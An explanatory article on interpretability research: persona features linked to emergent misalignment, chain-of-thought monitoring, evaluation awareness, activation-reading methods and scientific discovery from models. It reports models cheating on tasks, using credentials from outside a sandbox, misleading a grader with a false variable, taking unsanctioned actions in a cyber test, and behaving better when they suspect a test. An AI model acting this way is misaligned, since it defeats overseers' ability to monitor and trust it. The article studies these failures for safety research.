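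The latent only partly controls the effect. Models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the pattern of behaviour that any one latent produced. Like the persona vectors used to track flattery, the latent measures one component of a model's character.

### Does the feature give early warning?

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. With 5 percent bad data, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, but the models scored 0 percent on the misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems also scored 0 percent, but the latent was more active and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

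The latent is therefore more sensitive than the test, but this isn't quite a forecast, because the team compared separately trained models with different amounts of bad data instead of following one model as it got worse. They had also chosen the latent using models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona was still in the top 100, so an auditor might have found it without knowing what to look for. But they warn that their case was easy, since the fine-tuning was short and the bad behaviour was obvious.

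Later work supports the causal claim more clearly than it supports the hope of a reliable warning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers.

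*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow training, but much of the apparent, almost immediate recovery after a handful of good examples depended on response length. With lengths equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. OpenAI had reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o, a result worth checking for the same dependence on response length.

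The two papers are compatible. A feature can cause misalignment without rising in every run before the behaviour appears, but a warning system needs one that rises every time.

### What a forecast needs beyond the finished model

A finished model contains little record of when its mechanisms formed, so researchers need checkpoints from training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned versions of an open model on secure and insecure code and tested them every 10 steps. The two groups began to differ in their coding before step 40, but in their misalignment only after about step 40. Both differences then kept growing, which suggests that stopping early would not have produced a model that had learned the task without becoming misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes also tracking internal measures of a model's characters during training and comparing them with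 those of models trained on harmless data. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake ordinary effects of fine-tuning for signs of misalignment.

Checkpoints show the order of events, but researchers also need the training data to find out where a trait came from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the features that controlled misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The starting model also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is closer to a forecast than most results in the area, although researchers already knew about the effect.

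Predicting an ability that no model has yet shown would require a theory of what networks learn and when. Parts of such a theory exist for artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to produce a row of bits, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell abruptly each time the network learned which three inputs determined another output. When the researchers built in a bias toward the right inputs, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. The models failed to learn rows of 32 bits unless each output depended on very few or very many inputs.

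In that task, the researchers could identify the obstacle and predict what would remove it. Ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern to compare a model's attention with. To predict when a model will be able to plan a cyberattack, researchers would first have to know which patterns it still has to learn.

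## What changes when models keep reasoning to themselves or notice tests?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer or act. For a while, reading it seemed an easier way for developers to find out whether a model was planning a cyberattack than studying its attention patterns. If a model writes that it intends to fake a test result, a person or another model can read the plan without needing a dictionary of features. Developers also had reason to expect the text to be informative on hard problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

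This argument doesn't cover reasoning that fits into a single pass through the layers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas internally and answered "Austin" without writing "Texas". More capable models can probably fit more reasoning into one pass. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model's system card reports stronger covert capabilities than before, though Anthropic considers them too weak to overturn its argument that the risk is low. Other things being equal, a model that can work out more without writing it down would be better at acting covertly.

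### What the text leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often made up justifications for those answers.

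An explanation that doesn't mention a hint is not necessarily unfaithful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava reported in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that left out the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

A monitor can also work with an incomplete record. The important property for safety is monitorability, or how reliably someone who reads the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour, and the evidence on it is mixed. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. The chain of thought may have offered innocent explanations for actions that the monitor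 should have questioned. The institute also points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so generalising from this result would be unwise. In other studies, reading the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not show.

In some of OpenAI's tests, chain-of-thought monitoring was less dependable for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, who quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that such monitoring is of little value where it matters, or soon will be. A decline in some tests doesn't support a conclusion that strong, and thezvi accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. But the decline is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on what the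 model writes.

### When a model recognises the test

Developers also rely on tests of how a model behaves, and these can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI looked for cases where six models wrote that they suspected a test. Exame reports that they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding tool.

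Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicions that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also makes good test results harder to interpret. In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave them tasks they mostly could not solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer model may be safer, or it may be better at recognising the test. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often but had a rate of 3.3 percent, which is mild evidence that the improvement is real.

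A model can also recognise a test without saying so. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic looked for this in its audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card omits how, and how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair because awareness that stops a model from cheating is far more worrying than awareness that makes it recheck its work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company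 believes.

An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a few days' work, and peralice deliberately chose the wording change that had been most revealing in an earlier experiment. If the result holds up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look more honest than it is.

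### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

The best-known case of researchers using a model's internals to deal with test recognition is Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the case is usually told, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent before release, but the model was recognising the tests. When researchers steered its activations away from that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had this case in mind when it praised a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts.

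Both figures could be right. Suppose a model identifies 95 percent of its test scenarios as tests, behaves well in all of those and misbehaves in 8 percent of the others. Its overall misbehaviour rate in testing is then 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percent, and a test with 100 runs would find no misbehaviour about two-thirds of the time. In real use, where the model rarely identifies its situation as a test, the rate could be close to 8 percent.

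However, steering might itself have caused the misbehaviour. As with other edits, a comparison with random vectors can rule out general damage but not a specific side effect. A prompt that mentions a test may also make a model represent being watched or having to follow rules. Subtracting the resulting vector could then make the model more reckless than it would be in any real situation.

Researchers can check that the vector at least affects what it is supposed to affect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards and away from test awareness on six evaluations. On all six, a separate method for reading activations detected more awareness when they steered towards it and less when they steered away. This supports the vector's name, but it does not show that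 the vector changes nothing else.

The best check is to remove the suspicion without intervening on the activations, for example by making the scenario more realistic. If the model then misbehaves about as often as it did under steering, the steering probably did not create the behaviour. If it still behaves well, either the new scenario also looked like a test or the steering caused the earlier misbehaviour. Without this comparison, the Sonnet 4.5 result is good evidence that the 0 percent rate was unreliable, but weak evidence that the true rate was 8 percent.

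Anthropic has continued to use the approach. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has one section on measuring unspoken evaluation awareness and another on inhibiting the model's internal representations of it.

### Reading words from the middle layers

A probe or steering vector for test awareness only helps researchers who already suspect the model notices tests. Two methods from 2026 are meant to put a model's unspoken content into words without requiring researchers to name the concept first.

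*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It takes the residual stream at one token and one layer and returns a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later.

To build the lens, the team measured how a small change to each number in the stream at layer ℓ changes each number in the stream at the final layer. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged the tables over many positions in a thousand prompts:

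J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and apply the model's usual last steps, which are a rescaling (norm), the output weights W_U and a conversion to probabilities (softmax):

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

Averaging over contexts separates a concept from how a model uses it in one prompt. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in every context, and raises the score for "eight" by 5 but only in the 1 percent of contexts that ask about legs. The average effects are 1 and 0.05, so the J-lens reads the direction as "spider". An older method, the logit lens, applies the output weights directly to the middle layers. This works only if directions mean the same thing at every layer, so its readouts are unintelligible in many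 earlier layers. The J-lens corrects for changes between layers, but its readouts are still mostly noise in about the first third of the network.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, but only a few directions are strongly active at a time. The J-space consists of the activations one can build by adding up a small number of these directions. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

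The evidence that models use the J-space is causal. Anthropic reports in a summary that once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the team prevented the model from using its J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something else when interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. To test this, they trained a model to state ethical principles when stopped and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when it wasn't interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readouts. Ablating those representations largely reversed the improvement.

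The lens also gave useful results on models with known flaws. Its readouts included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests of other models, the readouts included words such as "fake" and "fictional". Ablating the representations behind these words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This ablation resembles the Sonnet 4.5 experiment and needs the same checks, especially because a representation of "fake" may have functions besides marking a test.

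The lens produces a list of single words, which leaves little room for a made-up explanation, but readers can easily add one when they interpret the list. For example, "fake" could refer to the whole scenario or to a forged invoice within it. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, unless researchers extend it. It describes an activation's average effect, which may differ from its effect in the prompt being studied.

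In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain that some positions contribute very noisy effects to the average, and they address some of this noise with their J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also traces effects backwards through the network in a different way and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

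### Descriptions in full sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce a written description of an activation. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses an activation and tries to restore it, but the compressed version is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser V, receives the activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training minimises

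loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The team trains the reconstructor directly on its errors and the verbaliser by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that allow a better reconstruction more likely. They measure success by the share of variation explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

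This loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The team prevented this by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

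The team then tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two sets of activations. The steering worked only about half the time, but "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

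A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because the edit did not contain the answer. The team asked for an odd number, while the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference vector, it gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector.

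To measure unspoken test awareness, the team took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any of them referred to a test. In one blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". More than 5 percent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those no response mentioned being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

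Nobody can look up what a model believes, so the team checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. Besides steering the model, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. The percentages themselves mean little, because checking more tokens would raise them. On the blackmail evaluation as a whole, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, because the 50 tokens it checked often missed the relevant passage.

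The descriptions contain many false statements, which is their most serious weakness. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly the same throughout training. The descriptions were more often right about general themes than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

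The team could measure these error rates only for claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. A claim that the model suspects a trap can't be checked this way, so the error rate for such claims may be higher or lower. The description also depends on which part of the network researchers examine. In the model organism with the hidden preference for chocolate in recipes, descriptions from just before the middle of the network identified the reward model's biases as the cause, while those from two thirds of the way through did not.

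Even so, the descriptions helped AI agents audit that model. Agents given the descriptions could find the root cause without access to the training data, while agents given sparse autoencoders did not do so reliably. The descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search the data from every stage of training. They did not help agents that could search only the text from the first stage, where a plain search already worked well.

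In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach warns against rewarding models when descriptions of their activations look harmless. A model might then learn to produce activations that yield such descriptions without changing its behaviour, and auditors would lose a source of evidence. Rewarding innocent-looking chains of thought carries a similar risk.

### What internals add to an investigation

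Such evidence is most clearly valuable when a model has done something wrong and the record doesn't establish why. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The assessment examines one of the nine transcripts in depth and then turns to the other eight.

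A transcript can show what a model did in such a case, but not always whether the model believed its target was part of the exercise. A model that mistakes a real server for a simulated one has a different flaw from a model that recognises the server as real and carries on. The model's written reasoning may reveal which flaw it has, but that reasoning can be incomplete or false. Evidence from the model's internals could help distinguish the two flaws, if researchers confirm it by another method.

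Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how this worked in smaller investigations before the release of two Claude models. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. From the transcript, this could be a deliberate lie about the tool's output. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the output, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph independently showed that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's.

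In a training transcript, Mythos Preview was asked to write a script without macros, which are a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. Descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, which made the behaviour look worse than the carelessness a reader might have assumed. The model's written output included no reference to the grader or to misleading it.

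A third case led to a fix. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the training data.

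## Can people learn from a model what it knows and they do not?

Anthropic studied the internals of Opus 4.6 to learn about the model itself. Researchers can also study a network to learn about its subject, such as chess, proteins or a disease. They hope a model that outperforms people at a task represents something about the task that nobody has discovered yet.

A model can outperform people without knowing anything they could learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. People can learn little from a chess program that wins only by checking far more positions than they can, because nobody can copy its speed. The team therefore looks for new knowledge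 and new uses of existing knowledge. They write M for what the machine knows and H for what people know, and search for M − H, the part that only the machine has. Their best-known example is a move in the board game Go that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both him and the commentators. But one surprising move isn't enough to show the general idea behind it.

### Microscope AI

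AI safety researchers call this aim microscope AI. The usual source is Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he describes as his own interpretation of what Olah believes. Olah credits Cammarata with the term and says that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen deeply influenced the idea.

Microscope AI is a proposal to train a network to model some part of the world and then study its internals, instead of letting it act or give advice. People would learn from the network and make the decisions themselves. Supporters think this is safer because a network that doesn't model the consequences of its outputs can't choose them in order to manipulate anyone. That seems right for a network trained only to predict DNA sequences, but it is less clear for a general assistant that has learned a lot about how people react. Microscope AI is also far more work than asking a capable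 model for the answer.

### Searching without a list of concepts

Researchers first looked inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, for concepts that people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network, which is good evidence that people and the program share concepts. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept that nobody knows how to label.

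Unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders suit this aim better because they can find directions that nobody has a name for. Even if the dictionary misses many such directions, a single real discovery is enough for the method to succeed.

Discoveries are hard to recognise because researchers have no existing labels to compare a new concept's latent with, as they do for known concepts. A latent that matches no known concept may be a discovery, a mixture of several familiar concepts or an accident of training. Even a latent that looks coherent may not be a discovery, since autoencoders also find readable latents in networks with random weights.

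### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

To address this problem, Schut and colleagues filtered their candidate concepts and then tested them on people. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The team began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 percent of the points in a match. Choosing the right move in these positions therefore probably required something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

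For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rejected. They then looked for a direction v that separated the two at every step t:

v · z_t(chosen) ≥ v · z_t(rejected)

Here z_t is the list of activations after t moves. Suppose the list has only two numbers, and goes from (3, 1) to (4, 2) in the chosen line and from (1, 1) to (2, 3) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) works because the chosen line scores 3 and then 4, while the rejected line scores 1 and then 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where the chosen line scores 2 and the rejected line scores 3. Among the directions that work, the method picks the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most of them at zero. When a plan is meant to avoid something, the method reverses the inequality. It needs no human labels because AlphaZero's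 own preferences determine which line counts as chosen and which as rejected.

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The team therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

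A second filter tested for novelty. The team recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones. The test is indirect because it measures which patterns occur in people's games, and players may know an idea that they rarely get to use.

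The students in the final test were four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each was tested on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

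All four players improved. The largest gain was from 0 to 5 puzzles out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 to 7 out of 16. (The published table gives that player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the percentages fit 7 out of 16.) Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one successful case, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and still be better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. For another concept, playing for space despite having fewer pieces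 or pawns, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a later one.

The study only weakly supports the claim that people can learn from a network's internals. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The lesson may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, though the team considers this less likely with such experienced players. A second group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but the team ran that comparison only for the AI students.

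The scoring is also limited because it counted an answer as correct only when it matched AlphaZero's choice. This is a sensible standard, since AlphaZero plays far better than any person, but the study did not test whether the grandmasters then won more games.

### Proteins and genomes

Biologists have more to gain from this aim, since models trained on millions of sequences may represent patterns that nobody has catalogued. *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a language model trained on proteins. Many of the latents matched biologists' existing annotations, such as labels for particular parts of a protein. Others were coherent but matched none, and a language model wrote descriptions of them.

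*InterPLM* describes two kinds of possible discovery. In the first, a latent for a known feature activates on a protein that lacks the corresponding label, which may mean the database is incomplete. This kind is easier to check because biologists already know what to look for. The second, more ambitious kind is "potentially new protein motifs", meaning recurring patterns in proteins. A recurring pattern in ESM-2's activations is a reason to examine those proteins, but establishing what the pattern does requires measurements on the proteins themselves.

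Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA, is a case that other researchers have tested. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers and searched for latents that were more active on DNA with a known biological property. They found latents for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and used them to annotate the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. The autoencoder was trained without labels, but the search relied on existing ones, so most of what they found was already known.

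The most interesting latent responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a kind of immune memory. It still activated when the team scrambled those pieces, so it was probably responding to where viral DNA belongs and not just to memorised sequences. The latent was also active in some regions that geNomad, an established detection tool, had not labelled as viral. Those regions contained genes associated with prophages, which makes them plausible prophages, but this check was also computational. A version of the paper published in Nature, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, includes experimental validation of DNA that Evo 2 generated, but not of its latents.

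*LAMBDA* (LeAnn Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The latent picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad. The latent came close to the trained classifier, which is impressive because nobody trained it to detect prophages. But geNomad is more accurate overall, so a disagreement between it and the latent is weak evidence that geNomad has missed something.

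The same team examined 305 regions that at least two genomic models had flagged as viral but that were not labeled viral in the reference data. After reviewing the genes in each region, they classed 22 as likely viruses and 92 as possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA or were unlikely to be viral. The models flagged these regions using ordinary classifiers, so the numbers do not measure how often an unexplained latent is a discovery. They do suggest that when a model disagrees with the reference data, it has usually not found a clear new example. The 22 likely viruses also suggest that the reference data are incomplete, which makes the models' measured accuracy somewhat too low.

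Tests of dictionaries have a related problem. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found Evo 2's latents more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, all based on existing annotations of the human genome. These evaluations are a reasonable way to check that a dictionary works, but they can't measure how well it captures concepts that biologists haven't discovered.

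### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

The strongest claim of a discovery comes from medicine. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) examines Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades can help detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, small chemical marks on DNA, so Goodfire expected the model to rely mainly on those marks.

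Probes showed that the activations contained both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but couldn't show which of them the diagnosis depended on. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

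Goodfire next tested the idea without the network. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. It then trained a simple classifier on these 11, using data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used by the simple classifier | AUC on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
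|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This goes further than checking that the network uses fragment length, because the signal also appeared in people whose data the classifier was not trained on. The classifier that used all three kinds of information did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general. But the test included only 25 people, so the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and fragment length alone may be little better than guessing. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" obtained by reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). That claim is too strong for a pilot study of this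 size.

It is also unclear how much researchers needed the network, since they could have borrowed the idea of measuring fragment length from cancer research. Goodfire's more modest description of the contribution as "hypothesis triage" seems right, because the network helped Goodfire decide which of many possible signals to test first.

### Why the final test is outside the network

Even an accurate explanation of a network can be wrong about the world. The image models that identified fish by the fingers holding them had found a real pattern in their training photographs, but a biologist would learn nothing about fish from it. Fragment length could be a similar case, since Goodfire acknowledges that it may reflect either the disease or how the data were collected.

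If ablating the fragment-length latents made the diagnosis less accurate, researchers would learn that the network relies on fragment length, but not why fragment length correlates with the diagnosis. To find out, they need evidence that could contradict the network, such as blood samples from many more people, collected and processed in the same way whether or not the person has the disease. They would then need an experiment to establish how the disease changes the fragments. Goodfire says that tests in larger groups are under way.

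## Which method suits which aim?

The aim of a study determines what counts as evidence, and therefore which method is worth trying. For example, explaining how Pleiades reaches a diagnosis requires different experiments from learning about Alzheimer's disease.

| Aim | Question | Evidence needed | Method that fits | Cheaper baseline to beat | Model property most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
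| Monitor a known problem | Is it happening in this conversation? | Few misses at a fixed false-alarm rate, on unfamiliar inputs | Probe | A small model that reads the text | Activations also contain cues that merely accompany the problem |
| Find an unknown problem | Is anything wrong with this model? | Auditors find flaws nobody told them about and clear sound models | Readouts of activations, followed up with prompts | An agent that only talks to the model | The flaw leaves no unusual trace in the activations |
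| Explain a behaviour | Which steps produced this answer? | Changing a step changes the answer as predicted | Activation patching or circuit tracing | Editing the prompt | Other parts compensate for a removed one |
| Change a behaviour | Can we change it and nothing else? | The change holds on rephrased prompts and has few side effects | Steering or ablation | A prompt, then further training | Directions overlap |
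| Rule out an ability | Is the model unable to do this? | A complete account of the relevant mechanisms | None yet for large models | Experts trying hard to elicit the ability | Concepts are spread over many neurons |
| Predict the next model | Will it have this ability or flaw? | A forecast made before training comes true | Internal measures tracked across checkpoints | Extrapolating test scores | Abilities can form abruptly |
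| Design a better model | Which change would help? | The finished model is cheaper or better | Ablation, or studying a mechanism that a design lacks | Trial and error | A part that seems useless may be a backup |
| Learn about the world | Does the model know something people don't? | Confirmation outside the model | Unsupervised search for new concepts | Ordinary statistics on the same data | The model may rely on quirks of its training data |

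Editing the prompt can often answer people's questions about a model's behavior without circuit tracing. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a case in which Gemma 3 27B explained a short program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, gave the wrong range for a function that picks random numbers. When an AI agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model. This test does not reveal which layers were involved, but a programmer doesn't need to know that to avoid the mistake.

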